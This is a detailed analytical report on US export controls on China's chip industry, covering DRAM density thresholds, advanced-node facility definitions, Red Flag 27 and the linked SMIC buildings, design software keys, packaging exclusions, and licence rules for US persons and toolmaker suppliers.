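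The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave this as one reason for dropping half-pitch in December 2024. The other was stacking, which multiplies the memory above a given area of circuit board without changing the half-pitch. BIS was particularly concerned about stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that an AI processor with slower memory would spend most of its time waiting for data.

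BIS replaced half-pitch with two direct measures, cell area and memory density. It took the figures from the same industry roadmap, which lists an 18-nanometre chip as having a cell area of 0.00194 square micrometres and a density of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS said it intended to keep the current effect of the controls and prevent future workarounds.

The new test excluded existing plants. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the roadmap describes a theoretical model, and DRAM sold as 18-nanometre has larger cells and lower density. Rounding made the thresholds slightly harder to meet. The December text required a cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres and a density greater than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, so even the roadmap's 18-nanometre chip would have met neither criterion. The next month, BIS loosened the thresholds and added a criterion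 based on the number of through-silicon vias.

| Exporters had to comply from | Half-pitch | Cell area (µm²) | Density (Gb/mm²) | Vias per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 18 nm or less | None | None | None |
| 31 December 2024 | Dropped | Below 0.0019 | Above 0.288 | None |
| 31 January 2025 | Dropped | Below 0.0026 | Above 0.20 | More than 3,000 |

BIS said the January figures clarified what it had meant to capture, but it acknowledged that they imposed controls at DRAM plants that the December definition had not covered. These statements are consistent if the December figures were a mistake, which seems the most likely explanation.

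The January correction brought a chip from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main DRAM maker, within the definition. TechInsights measured the 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, which went on sale around the start of 2025, and found a die of about 67 square millimetres and a cell of about 0.0020 square micrometres. Its density is therefore about 0.24 gigabits per square millimetre (16 divided by 67). The chip meets neither the cell-area nor the density threshold set in December but meets both January thresholds, so a plant making only that chip would have been outside the definition for a month.

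Through-silicon vias are vertical wires that run through a die and connect it to the dies above and below. An HBM die can have more than 5,000 of them, while most ordinary DRAM has none. The via-count criterion therefore covers plants that make HBM dies with older, larger cells.

Density can also change after a wafer leaves the plant. Under the definition, a stack's density is its total capacity divided by its footprint, so two dies of 0.12 gigabits per square millimetre, each well below the threshold, reach 0.24 when one sits directly on the other. If the stack is packaged, the package's larger area is used instead, which lowers the figure. The back-end exclusion covers only steps that leave a chip's technology level unchanged, so it is unclear whether the company that does the stacking is exempt.

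The December note on measurement also used the wrong unit, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* shows. It called for capacity in gigabytes, although the threshold was in gigabits. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so anyone who followed the note literally would have got a density one-eighth of the correct figure. The current text uses gigabits and adds a rule for single dies.

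### What a facility is

Section 744.23 applies to items for developing or producing chips at a "facility" where "production" of advanced-node chips "occurs". Section 772.1 defines a facility as "a building or outdoor area in which people use an item" built, installed, produced or developed for a particular purpose. This definition is not specific to chips, and companies asked whether it meant the plant that forms the circuits or the one that packages them. The National Law Review reports that the answer was the building where production at the restricted level takes place.

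Production here excludes the back-end steps and has no minimum volume, so a building that makes only a few hundred advanced wafers a month still counts as an advanced-node facility.

When a company has old and new lines on one site, the licence requirement for the old lines depends on whether they share a building with the new ones. Suppose a Chinese chipmaker has a 14-nanometre line and a 55-nanometre line. If they share a building, an American supplier needs a licence to send a pump for either, because the rule covers items for making any chips at the facility. If the 55-nanometre line has its own building, this provision does not require a licence to send the same pump there. The company would presumably rather construct a second building than put both lines in one.

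A plant's classification matters even for a company such as SMIC, which is on the Entity List and already needs licences for most American goods. BIS has long reviewed some applications to supply SMIC's older plants case by case. If the plant receiving the goods counts as an advanced-node facility, section 744.23 adds a separate presumption of denial.

### The linked SMIC buildings

Large chip companies often join neighbouring plants with an enclosed bridge, through which an automated system carries wafers between them. In December 2024 BIS added a warning sign, Red Flag 27, for buildings connected so that production can run across them. Each building is still a separate facility in principle, but if advanced production occurs in one, the exporter has to treat both as a single facility unless it can show that the building receiving its goods is not involved. BIS tells exporters to resolve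 the matter by asking it for an advisory opinion.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the US House committee on competition with China, complained that the new rules still left a gap because they treated SMIC's plants inconsistently, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers fire back at governments chip sanctions against China*. SMIC's Beijing operation, which makes chips at 28 to 180 nanometres, faced a strict policy of denial. In Shanghai, SMIC's older Fab 1, which makes chips at 90 to 350 nanometres, could still buy equipment for its 200-millimetre wafers, although a wafer bridge connects it to SN1, a plant that can make chips in the 6-nanometre class.

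Red Flag 27 seems to address at least part of this complaint. If the two buildings count as one facility, Fab 1 comes under section 744.23, and the new licence exception that Moolenaar objected to cannot override that section. It is less certain that they count as one. SN1 uses 300-millimetre wafers, and machines set up for one size cannot normally process the other, so a supplier could argue that no chip crosses the bridge during production. That argument fits the main text of the red flag. The example in its note is broader, requiring only that the buildings be physically connected and that one of them make advanced chips, so a cautious exporter would follow the note.

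A company can also avoid the red flag by not building a bridge and moving wafers between the buildings by van, since wafers travel in sealed boxes. If the second building does any front-end work on advanced chips, production still legally occurs there, but without a bridge that work is much harder for a supplier to detect.

### Plants that are hard to classify

**Plants under construction.** BIS is unlikely to let suppliers equip a new plant freely until its first wafer comes out, even though production does not yet "occur" there. Knowledge under the EAR extends to future events, and a company installs nearly all its machines before production starts, so the literal reading would exempt every new plant when it buys the most equipment. When the US government restricted supplies to the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong, the market research firm TrendForce reported that equipment makers could lose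 billions of dollars in sales, particularly those supplying plants under construction or being refitted for more advanced chips.

Machines are often stored in a warehouse until the building is ready. BIS says that moving a machine from the warehouse to the plant is not a transfer if that plant was the intended user when the machine was exported. Whether a licence is needed therefore depends on what the supplier knew at the time of export, unless the use changes before installation. If the owner decides to make 14-nanometre chips in a plant planned for 28-nanometre chips, installing the machine there is a new use and can require a licence.

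**Research lines.** The EAR class everything before serial production as development, including prototypes and pilot production. A building that houses only a pilot line for 7-nanometre chips is therefore arguably not a facility where production occurs, even though a company may learn to make the chips there. If the line shares a building with a commercial advanced plant, the rule covers it, because the supplies are then for development at an advanced-node facility. The exemption for separate research buildings, if BIS accepts that it exists, is easy to abuse, because a company could keep calling its output a pilot run while selling the chips, and the regulations set no numerical limit on a pilot. Many of the machines such a line needs would still require a licence because the machines themselves are controlled.

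A mature plant that could upgrade does not count as an advanced-node facility unless it makes, or is going to make, advanced chips. This excludes many plants, since much of the equipment for 28-nanometre chips also works for finer ones. BIS recognised this in December 2024, when it moved seven types of equipment to a less strict entry on the control list because plants of many kinds use them. The most obvious signal of a switch is an order from a supposedly mature plant for a machine designed for advanced chips. This is another warning sign, and the supplier has to resolve the mismatch before shipping. But a plant that already has the equipment it needs would not have to place such an order.

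Light of a given wavelength can print lines only so close together. A plant with older machines can get round this limit by printing one set of lines, then a second set in the gaps. If a machine can print lines 80 nanometres apart, two passes reduce the spacing to 40 nanometres and four reduce it to 20, provided each pass lines up with the last to within a few nanometres. Each extra pass adds cost and chances for error. SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips in roughly this way, without the extreme-ultraviolet machines its foreign competitors use.

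Legally, this is the simplest case, because the definition depends on the finished chip, however the plant makes it. But this also means that a supplier cannot tell what a plant makes from the age of its lithography machines. Equipment for measuring and improving alignment is a better clue, and BIS added some of it to the control list for that reason.

### Buildings, companies or the whole country

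The main argument for a building test is that it limits the damage to ordinary trade. BIS described its approach in 2023 as using a "scalpel", and most chips made in Chinese plants go into products like cars, chargers and washing machines. TrendForce puts China's share of recent quarterly revenue at about 35 percent for Lam Research and 30 percent for Applied Materials, two of the largest American toolmakers. A wider ban would also cost them sales to mature plants and give Chinese customers more reason to buy elsewhere. Suppliers can check what a building is used for, since their engineers usually install and maintain the machines on site. The test also applies whatever the plant's owner is called, so a company can't avoid it by setting up a new subsidiary.

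But a company can move engineers and spare parts between its plants, and use profits from old chips to fund research on new ones. One commenter warned BIS in 2023 that Chinese chipmakers might resell part or all of a production line to a company making military products. BIS replied that such transfers already needed a licence, and that suppliers' on-site staff and Chinese import certificates could help detect them. This reply is reasonable for a large lithography machine that needs constant attention from its maker, but much less convincing for small parts such as valves.

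The Bureau of Industry and Security has partly accepted the argument for targeting companies. In December 2024 it kept the building test but also added or modified Entity List entries for organisations involved in developing and producing advanced-node chips. Suppliers had asked for this because they wanted to check customers against a list of names instead of investigating buildings. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would go further by naming SMIC, Hua Hong and other leading companies in the statute.

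Lists of companies also go out of date. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McGuire (2025) argued that they cannot keep up with China's rapid building programme and complicated corporate structures. McGuire wanted country-wide limits on all equipment capable of advanced production, in addition to comprehensive restrictions on advanced plants and toolmakers. The argument is persuasive for machines. Under a country-wide rule, the supplier needs to know only what the machine can do, which it knows better than anyone, and nobody has to decide whether an empty shell, a pilot line or a mature plant about to upgrade counts as advanced. However, the rule would also harm plants that would have used the same machines for ordinary chips, and that harm could be large because so much equipment is used for both.

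It would not replace the building test, though, because it would not cover the ordinary seals, gases and filters that advanced plants also need. To control those goods, BIS has to identify either the plant or its owner. The building test does this with the least disruption to other buyers, but it depends on suppliers finding out what happens inside the building.

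## Goods, design software and staff support for advanced-node plants

A chip plant uses acids, solvents, gases and polishing slurry every day, and its machines need a steady supply of seals, filters and pump parts. Most of these goods can go to an ordinary Chinese plant without a licence, but paragraph (a)(2) of section 744.23 requires one for an advanced-node plant. The same paragraph also covers chip-design software and plants whose node is unknown. Section 744.6 separately restricts Americans' support for chip plants when the goods involved are not subject to the EAR.

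### Any item for an advanced-node plant

An exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it knows that an advanced-node facility in a restricted country will use the item to develop or produce chips. Even a ten-dollar gasket needs a licence, because the consolidated text from the Bureau of Industry and Security sets no minimum value for this requirement and allows no licence exceptions to it.

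The rule covers only items that help make chips, so it excludes a coffee machine or payroll software for the plant. Air filters are less clear, but BIS would probably treat clean-room filters as production goods, unlike office filters, because dust ruins wafers.

The chip-plant paragraph can cover spare parts, even though it mentions only development and production, whereas the supercomputer paragraph lists maintenance and repair. In its 2023 answers to public comments, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that replacement parts for working machines fall outside the paragraph on toolmakers, but told exporters to check them against the one on chip plants. A supplier therefore can't rely on the argument that a new pump seal repairs a machine and does not produce a chip. The seal needs a licence if it is for a machine that makes advanced chips, but not if the machine is in a mature plant.

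Several commenters feared that controls on EAR99 goods would push American suppliers out of the Chinese chip industry and hand their customers to foreign competitors. BIS replied that it did not generally control such goods for ordinary chips. Another supplier worried that it would lose its main advantage, fast delivery, if it had to wait for a licence. BIS said that companies can apply before they have an order and a licence generally lasts four years. This helps suppliers of Korean-owned plants in China, who can expect approval, but does little for suppliers of Chinese-owned advanced plants, whose applications BIS normally refuses.

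The rule also applies several steps up the supply chain. Suppose an American company sells valves to a pump maker in Japan, knowing that the pumps will go to an advanced plant in Shanghai. According to BIS, the company needs a licence to send the valves to Japan, however many intermediate products lie between the valve and the plant. If it ships without one, later parties cannot rely on the de minimis rule, which normally exempts foreign products from the EAR if they contain little controlled US content.

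The same commenter also asked whether the requirement applies when only a small, unknown share of the foreign products will end up in such plants. BIS answered only that knowledge of the prohibited use triggers the requirement, so a valve maker with hundreds of customers in Japan has no clear guidance on how much it must know about any one batch.

### When the supplier does not know the node

The unknown-node rule covers a much shorter list of goods. It applies only to product groups B (production and test equipment), C (materials), D (software) and E (technology) in Category 3 (electronics) of the Commerce Control List. It excludes group A, which contains finished chips and other electronic parts, as well as EAR99 goods and everything in other categories. A vacuum pump listed under materials processing is therefore outside the rule even if a chip plant will use it.

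The list includes entries 3B991 and 3B992, which cover older or simpler equipment that can normally go to China without a licence. One commenter asked BIS to drop these entries from the neighbouring paragraph on toolmakers, partly to spare plants that make older chips. BIS answered that a supplier needs no licence to send such equipment to a plant if it knows the plant makes only older chips.

A supplier that does not know the node therefore needs a licence under this rule for Category 3 goods but not for EAR99 goods. BIS did not explain the difference, but it makes practical sense, because a company selling an etching machine can ask what the plant makes, while a company selling screws through three distributors usually cannot.

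Some sellers of Category 3 goods, however, are in the same position as the screw maker. BIS gave the example of a distributor that knows some of its goods go to mature plants but cannot trace the rest. The distributor needs a licence for the whole quantity unless it can separate out the goods that fall outside the rule. If it sells 100 drums of a listed light-sensitive coating and can trace 70 particular drums to mature plants, only the other 30 need a licence. If it knows only that about 70 percent of its sales go to such plants, all 100 drums need a licence.

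The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that this "may present a compliance challenge", but defended the rule on national security grounds. It added that Chinese companies that are open with suppliers about what they make will be less affected. This gives mature plants a good reason to share information and advanced plants an equally good reason to lie, in which case the rule depends on whether the supplier notices the lie.

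Commenters also predicted that suppliers would abandon sales to what turned out to be mature-node plants, or lose those sales while waiting for a licence. BIS shared the concern but expected the problem to shrink as companies got used to the rule, as had happened after it published guidance on an earlier control on military users.

The rule on advanced-node plants has no product list. One of BIS's answers could mislead readers on this point, because it says that a catch-all licence requirement applies only under the unknown-node rule and that all the other end-use controls have specific product lists. The text of the regulation prevails over that answer.

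### Three shipments

The following examples assume that the plants are Chinese-owned, that none of them is on the Entity List, and that no other restriction applies.

A supplier needs a licence to send a solvent or a standard seal, both EAR99, to a plant if it knows that the plant makes 7-nanometre chips and will use the goods to make them. BIS will presume denial unless a foreign-made item outside the licence requirement does the same job, in which case it will review the application case by case. That exception could matter for goods as common as these.

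A supplier needs no licence to send the same seal to a plant whose node is unknown, because the unknown-node rule does not cover EAR99 goods. The supplier does need one if it is aware of a high probability that the plant makes advanced chips, because the EAR treat such awareness as knowledge.

The supplier must also be sure that the part is EAR99. Entry 3B991 covers both the equipment it lists and parts "specially designed" for that equipment. A standard sealing ring that fits any pump is normally EAR99, but a wafer clamp made for one model of etching machine may well belong in 3B991. The clamp would then need a licence for a plant whose node is unknown, even though it costs a tiny fraction of the machine's price.

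If a supplier does not know which node a chip plant produces, it needs a licence under the unknown-node rule to send an ordinary etching machine, listed in entry 3B991. A machine designed for the most precise etching, listed in entry 3B001, needs a licence for China whatever the plant makes, and the unknown-node rule is a second ground for requiring one. If the supplier then establishes that the plant makes only 55-nanometre chips, it can send the ordinary machine without a licence. The more precise machine still needs one, but BIS reviews the application case by case instead of presuming denial.

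| Item | Plant makes only older chips | Node unknown | Plant makes advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent or standard seal (EAR99) | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Part designed for an ordinary etching machine (3B991) | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Ordinary etching machine (3B991) | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Most precise etching machines (3B001) | Licence | Licence | Licence |

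### Why Footnote 5 companies are excluded

Both rules on supplying chip plants exclude goods going to companies marked with Footnote 5 on the Entity List. These companies remain tightly controlled because their listings carry their own licence requirements, which also cover certain foreign-made goods. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the December 2024 listings aimed to impair the companies' current or potential work on advanced-node chips or the machines that make them.

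The exclusion is probably meant mainly to avoid conflicting review policies. If section 744.23 also applied to these companies, each sale would fall under two sets of review standards and exceptions. BIS generally applies the stricter policy where two overlap, so the general presumption of denial could override a more lenient policy officials wrote for a particular company.

The exclusion depends on the company's own listing, so if a Footnote 5 company opens a new plant through an unlisted subsidiary, section 744.23 applies to that plant as usual. The exclusion also does not cover the rule on design software.

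### Design software

Engineers design chips with two broad kinds of software. Electronic computer-aided design (ECAD) software turns a description of what a chip should do into a layout of transistors and wires, and checks the layout for errors. Technology computer-aided design (TCAD) software simulates the physics of a transistor and the manufacturing steps that form it, so engineers can test a change without running wafers through a plant.

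In 2023 BIS said that a building used only for development does not count as an advanced-node facility, because a wider test would have covered offices that design ordinary products, such as smartphone chips, for production elsewhere. This left design companies outside the any-item rule even when a Chinese plant was going to make their chips. In December 2024 BIS added a rule that requires a licence for ECAD and TCAD software and technology when the exporter knows that they will be used to design an advanced-node chip for production in a restricted country.

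The rule depends on where the plant is, not where the designer is. It does not apply when a company in Shenzhen uses American software to design a 5-nanometre phone chip for production in Taiwan. But if a company in Munich designs a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC will make in Shanghai, and the software supplier knows this, the supplier needs a licence to sell the software to the Munich company.

Software suppliers can often work out which plant a customer plans to use. To lay out a chip, a designer needs the plant's process design kit, a set of files describing the transistors and wires that the plant can make. Suppliers test their products with the kits of the large manufacturers and help customers when something fails, so a request for help with a Chinese 7-nanometre kit would be strong evidence that the customer plans to use a Chinese plant. But a customer who gets the kit directly from the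 plant and asks for no help gives the supplier little evidence. A company can also obtain the software to design a chip for a Taiwanese plant and later adapt the design for a Chinese one.

The United States can restrict design software even after a customer has obtained it, because design companies usually license it for a fixed period and it stops working unless the supplier issues a new key. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that a key falls in the same control entry as the software it unlocks, including keys that renew existing access. A supplier therefore has to consider what it knows about the customer at each renewal, much as a toolmaker does with each order for spare parts. This control does not work if the customer has a permanent licence or a cracked copy.

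### Packaging and testing

The exclusion for back-end steps began with complaints from makers of test equipment. One told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that it made no sense to require a licence for its machines based on the building where they were used, since testing a finished chip does not change its node or its number of memory layers. Another argued that testing was "use" of a chip and not "production". BIS accepted the first argument but rejected the second, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define production to include testing. It had already published guidance to that effect in January 2023, and in October it added the exclusion to section 744.23.

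BIS treats a machine that measures film thickness between manufacturing steps as front-end equipment because it helps control the process. Equipment that rejects faulty chips before delivery is exempt if the plant uses it exclusively in back-end stages that leave the technology level unchanged. But many plants test chips while they are still on the wafer and use the failures to adjust earlier steps, so the same machine can both reject faulty chips and help control the process. On a cautious reading, such a machine is not exempt.

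The exclusion also narrows only the word "production" and does not mention development. An advanced plant's engineers may use the same tester in development, to find faults in a new process before serial production begins.

The exclusion does not define "technology level", so it is hard to tell when packaging alters a chip's level. The most natural reading is that a step alters the level if it changes whether the chip meets the definition of an advanced-node chip. Under that reading, packaging almost never alters a logic chip's level, because it cannot change the shape of the transistors or the process that made them.

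A packaging company can place several processors side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin slab of wiring that carries data between them much faster than a circuit board can. Four 28-nanometre chips joined this way may do the work of a single, more advanced chip, though they use more power and space, but each is still a 28-nanometre chip. Paragraph (a)(2) would therefore not require American suppliers to get a licence to send solvents, seals and ordinary equipment to a Chinese company that does this work. The definition of advanced-node chips is not based on performance, although BIS might argue that "technology level" includes the performance of the finished package.

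DRAM is different because stacking two ordinary dies can push the product over the density threshold. When it does, stacking changes the technology level, and the building where it happens becomes an advanced-node facility.

Under this reading, a company that buys high-bandwidth memory (HBM) dies and stacks them usually has a good argument that its work is exempt. HBM dies usually have enough through-silicon vias to count as advanced-node chips before stacking, so bonding them together does not change their status. A company that stacks simpler dies that fall below the thresholds has a weaker argument, which is odd because HBM matters more for AI.

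BIS could avoid this result by treating any large gain in density or speed as a change in technology level. The case is also clearer if the company makes the vias itself. Drilling more than 3,000 holes through a plain die and filling them with metal brings the chip within the definition, so that step should count as production wherever it happens. Commercial HBM makers generally form these connections at the wafer plant, but a company trying to escape the rule could move the work to a separate building and call it packaging.

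BIS has controlled what packaging companies send out more strictly than what they receive. The January 2025 due diligence rule created a presumption that certain advanced logic chips fall under the most tightly controlled entry for AI chips, and set out ways for chip plants and packagers to rebut it. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removed some of those ways for chips from designers not on BIS's approved or authorised lists, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. These provisions can stop a packager from delivering a finished AI chip to a Chinese customer, but they do not cover an American company's sales of supplies to a packager in China.

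### Americans who support chip plants

Section 744.23 applies only to items subject to the EAR. Section 744.6 covers help that "US persons" give with other items, such as when an American engineer helps a Chinese company install Japanese machines in an advanced plant, or an American sales manager approves a shipment of German chemicals to it. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States.

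The legal form is unusual. Section 744.6 mainly restricts support for weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, and it allows BIS to notify people that an activity could involve such support. BIS used this power to notify every US person at once, through the regulation itself, that certain work for the Chinese chip industry needs a licence. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* gives the text as of August 2026, which covers three sets of goods outside the EAR:

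- any item that will help to develop or produce chips at an advanced-node facility in a restricted country;
- equipment, materials, software and technology of the kinds in Category 3, groups B to E, for a plant there whose node the person does not know;
- certain advanced chipmaking equipment, and some related software and technology, going to a restricted country for any use.

The two provisions on chip plants closely follow those in section 744.23, but they apply only to plants owned by companies headquartered in restricted countries. An American who services a Japanese machine at a Korean-owned plant in China therefore needs no licence under them, even if the plant makes advanced chips. An American spare part for the same plant is still subject to section 744.23.

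For these goods, a US person needs a licence to authorise a shipment, deliver it, or service the item, which includes installing and repairing it. Clerical work that carries out somebody else's decision does not need a licence. For example, an American director of a Chinese distributor needs a licence to approve the sale of German chemicals to an advanced plant, but an American bookkeeper can send the invoice without one. In its 2023 answers, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that legal advice, IT support and order processing also need no licence, provided that the staff doing this work do not make the decision. A freight company needs a licence if it delivers the goods.

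Commenters asked whether an American chief executive would be liable for a shipment they knew nothing about. BIS replied that it would look at the executive's role and at what they knew or should have known. It warned that keeping information from executives to avoid a licence requirement could itself be a violation.

The most important exemption covers individuals who work for a company headquartered in the United States or in one of two groups of friendly countries, as long as no company from a restricted country owns a majority of it. The groups include Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. An American who repairs Dutch lithography machines at an advanced plant in Shanghai needs no US licence if she works for the Dutch manufacturer, but she would need one to do the same job for a Chinese repair company. A freelancer can be exempt when working for one client but not when working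 for another.

The exemption covers only individuals. An American toolmaker that ships a foreign-made part from its branch in Singapore to a Chinese-owned advanced plant still needs a licence, even though its American employees do not.

Another exemption covers servicing the advanced equipment in the third group at plants that do not make advanced chips. For example, a US person may repair a foreign-made machine from this group at a plant known to make only 28-nanometre planar chips, but delivering the machine there would require a licence.

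The provisions on servicing have a gap because they apply only to items that are not subject to the EAR, and an American-made machine remains subject to the EAR wherever it is. Read literally, they do not cover an American who repairs such a machine for a Chinese-owned plant using only hand tools and experience. But a repair usually involves spare parts, software or the manufacturer's technical data, and sending any of these to an advanced plant needs a licence under section 744.23. Separate provisions forbid people from servicing a machine they know was exported illegally.

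### The withdrawal of staff in October 2022

BIS released the original rule on 7 October 2022, and the restrictions on US persons took effect five days later. They did not yet exempt employees of American or allied companies. Toolmakers had to decide within days which engineers stationed at customers' plants could keep working.

KLA and Lam Research, two of the largest American toolmakers, suspended support for machines at memory maker YMTC's Wuhan plant and began withdrawing their on-site staff. Installation of new machines also stopped. The Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving all customers in China while it worked out which plants the rule affected. Applied Materials estimated that the new rules would cost it about $400 million in sales that quarter.

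Some of this went further than the rule required, since ASML's instruction covered plants that made only older chips. Commenters later told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that companies had ended unrestricted work in China and disrupted supply chains. BIS replied that it regretted that companies "may have paused or ceased activities that were not ultimately restricted". The companies' caution is understandable, because they lost some revenue by withdrawing too many engineers but risked breaking a rule tied to weapons of mass destruction if they left one in a building the rule covered.

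BIS dealt with the most urgent problems through individual authorisations, and in October 2023 it introduced the exemption for employees of American and allied companies. It said the exemption would ease the compliance burden and remove a reason not to employ Americans in work that allied governments control or may later control themselves. The change greatly helped companies such as ASML, which no longer had to treat their American engineers separately, but it helped KLA and Lam Research less because many of their parts and much of their technical data are subject to the EAR anyway. BIS had already added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, so American suppliers needed licences to support it whatever chips it made.

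The exemption does not cover Americans who work directly for Chinese chip companies, several of which had engineers with American passports in senior posts. These employees have to get a licence, avoid the restricted work, leave the company or give up their US status.

Foreign owners of Chinese plants still worry about losing service. The Thai business news site Bangkokbiznews (2026) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory makers, have been testing Chinese equipment in case the United States tightens its limits on exports and maintenance. Chinese toolmakers charge 20 to 30 percent less than Western ones, according to the same report, so the two companies may have reason to switch even if the rules don't change.

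## Parts and technology for makers of front-end chipmaking equipment

Paragraph (a)(4) of section 744.23 requires a licence for many of the goods, software and technology that companies use to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in the restricted countries. It does so because a country that cannot buy an advanced etching machine can try to build one. If it succeeds, controls on imported machines and on their spare parts and service lose much of their effect.

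In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's decades-long effort to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry, including its funding of Chinese toolmakers. These toolmakers still depend partly on foreign suppliers. A chipmaking machine combines vacuum chambers, pumps, gas valves, power supplies, robots and control software, and even the leading American toolmakers buy many of these from specialist companies. Withholding one part can delay a Chinese machine whose design is otherwise finished.

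An American company needs no licence to send an ordinary etching machine to a Chinese plant that makes only older chips, but it needs one to send a listed part to a Chinese company that is building a similar machine. When one commenter called this inconsistent, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2023 that it wanted to prevent Chinese companies from developing and producing equipment that could undermine the other controls, and that exports of finished machines do not affect that aim.

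This makes sense as strategy, because a plant with American machines still needs American parts and service, which the United States can restrict if the plant moves to advanced chips. It also helps American toolmakers, because their Chinese competitors lose suppliers, but it hurts American companies that make parts. Selling a Chinese toolmaker a finished machine to copy would also need a licence, because the machine would then be an item for developing equipment.

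### Which machines count

The licence requirement depends on what the buyer is developing or producing. Paragraph (a)(4) refers to these entries on the Commerce Control List:

| Entry | Broad contents | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 3B001 | The most precise machines for growing crystal layers, implanting, etching, depositing, printing and cleaning | Certain masks |
| 3B002 | Specified test and inspection equipment | None |
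| 3B611 | Equipment for making and testing military electronics | None |
| 3B903 | Scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips | None |
| 3B991 | Ordinary machines for making electronic parts and materials | Finished masks and mask blanks |
| 3B992 | Ordinary equipment for testing and inspecting electronic parts and materials | None |
| 3B993 and 3B994 | Further chipmaking equipment that BIS put in separate entries in December 2024 | None |

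The paragraph also covers the components, assemblies and accessories in these entries, and the associated software and technology. A Chinese company that makes only wafer clamps for etching machines can therefore be subject to it.

Entry 3B991 makes the control very broad. One company told BIS that its existence depended on sending parts, software and technology to China for crystal pullers, the machines that draw the silicon ingots that are sliced into wafers. It had told its engineers to stop all work. BIS replied that it had issued authorisation letters for some such transactions, but that confidentiality rules prevented it from confirming whether this company had received one.

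Masks are plates carrying the pattern that a lithography machine projects onto a wafer. The EAR class them as equipment, but BIS exempted them because they are not used to develop or produce chipmaking machines. A Chinese mask maker can therefore buy listed supplies without a licence under this paragraph, but an American company still needs a licence to send a mask to an advanced-node plant.

The exemption was wider in October 2023, when it included blanks for extreme-ultraviolet masks and a whole group within 3B991 that also contains mask-making machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's consolidated text now exempts only certain masks and ordinary blanks, so a Chinese company that builds mask-making machines is no longer exempt.

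The December 2024 rule also stopped limiting the licence requirement to front-end equipment. BIS had introduced that limit in 2023, after a maker of test machines complained that its American suppliers could no longer send parts to China for machines that only test finished chips. BIS agreed that its reasons for excluding back-end work should apply to toolmakers too. It later decided that without the limit, exporters would no longer have to classify each machine as front-end or back-end. It also wanted to prevent Chinese companies from ordering parts for a back-end machine and using them in a front-end machine listed in the same entry.

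An American supplier now needs a licence to send a listed part to a Chinese company that builds final-test machines classified under entry 3B992. The back-end exclusion does not cover this shipment, because it applies only to the paragraph on chip plants and design. BIS has invited companies to identify entries with no front-end use, which it could remove from the list.

### What suppliers cannot send directly

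The direct provision, paragraph (a)(4)(i), requires a licence for any item with its own entry on the Commerce Control List if the exporter knows the item will be sent to or within a restricted country for use in developing or producing the listed equipment. The item can come from any category of the list, such as lasers, computers or machine tools.

An item can require a licence even if it does not become part of the machine. For example, many ordinary electronic test instruments are in entry 3A992, and most business computers also have an entry. Read literally, the provision requires a licence for an American workstation on which engineers will design a Chinese etching machine, but not for unlisted screws used in the machine.

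The technology covered by the provision is listed know-how such as drawings, manufacturing instructions and test methods. How the information is shared matters less, since an American engineer can release technology by explaining it in a meeting. BIS has warned people who acquired technology or source code in the United States that they may need a licence before releasing it to Chinese nationals.

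That warning matters because section 744.6, which restricts Americans' activities, has no provision specifically on support for toolmakers. An American engineer working for a toolmaker in Shanghai who handles only ordinary Japanese parts may fall outside both sections. But if the same engineer uses a former American employer's drawings for a wafer stage, the transfer of that technology could need a licence. BIS has also said it could add foreign companies to the Entity List for directing Americans to do such work with goods outside the EAR.

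The direct provision applies until a machine is fully developed and produced. BIS considers this process to include testing to qualify the machine for its eventual use, so a listed valve for a machine still undergoing qualification needs a licence. A replacement valve for a finished machine does not need one under this paragraph, although the paragraph on chip plants may apply.

The delivery address may not show which rule applies. A Chinese toolmaker can install a new machine at a customer's chip plant for trials, so a valve sent to the plant might be a replacement part or might be for the toolmaker's development work. To tell which, the supplier would probably need to know whether the customer had accepted the machine.

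### Pumps, valves, power supplies and optics

This control covered every item subject to the EAR when BIS created it in October 2022. One commenter argued that the wording did not cover ordinary screws and tubing that a toolmaker built into its machines. BIS disagreed, because production includes assembly. But in October 2023 it limited the control to items on the Commerce Control List, saying that goods not on the list (EAR99) were available from multiple sources.

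That reason does not fully explain why EAR99 goods for advanced-node plants need a licence, since many of those goods are widely available too. The number of companies each rule affects is a more convincing explanation. The any-item rule applies only to plants that make advanced chips, while paragraph (a)(4) covers companies that make even basic chipmaking equipment and its parts. Requiring a licence for every screw and cable sent to those companies would restrict much more ordinary trade.

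The exemption is narrower than it might seem, because the Commerce Control List includes many ordinary goods. Entry 2B999, for example, covers valves made of common stainless steels, larger industrial pumps and certain fittings for high-vacuum systems. Exporters can normally send these to China without a licence, but they need one if they know that a toolmaker will use the goods to produce listed equipment.

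A part, such as the wafer clamp for an etching machine, can also be listed because it is "specially designed" for listed equipment. The EAR definition of that term excludes simple fasteners, such as screws and bolts, and parts equivalent to those used in unlisted products that are in production. A standard motor that is also used in packing machines is therefore unlikely to count as specially designed, but one developed solely for a wafer stage may well count.

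The following examples are only a guide, because the classification depends on each part's specifications:

| Part | Likely to be exempt | Likely to need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | Small cooling-water pump for general use | Large industrial pump, or one designed for a chipmaking machine |
| Valve | Standard plastic valve for cooling water | Common stainless-steel valve, or one designed for high vacuum |
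| Power supply | Standard low-voltage unit | Radio-frequency generator designed for an etching machine |
| Optics | Standard catalogue lens | Projection lens designed for a lithography machine |

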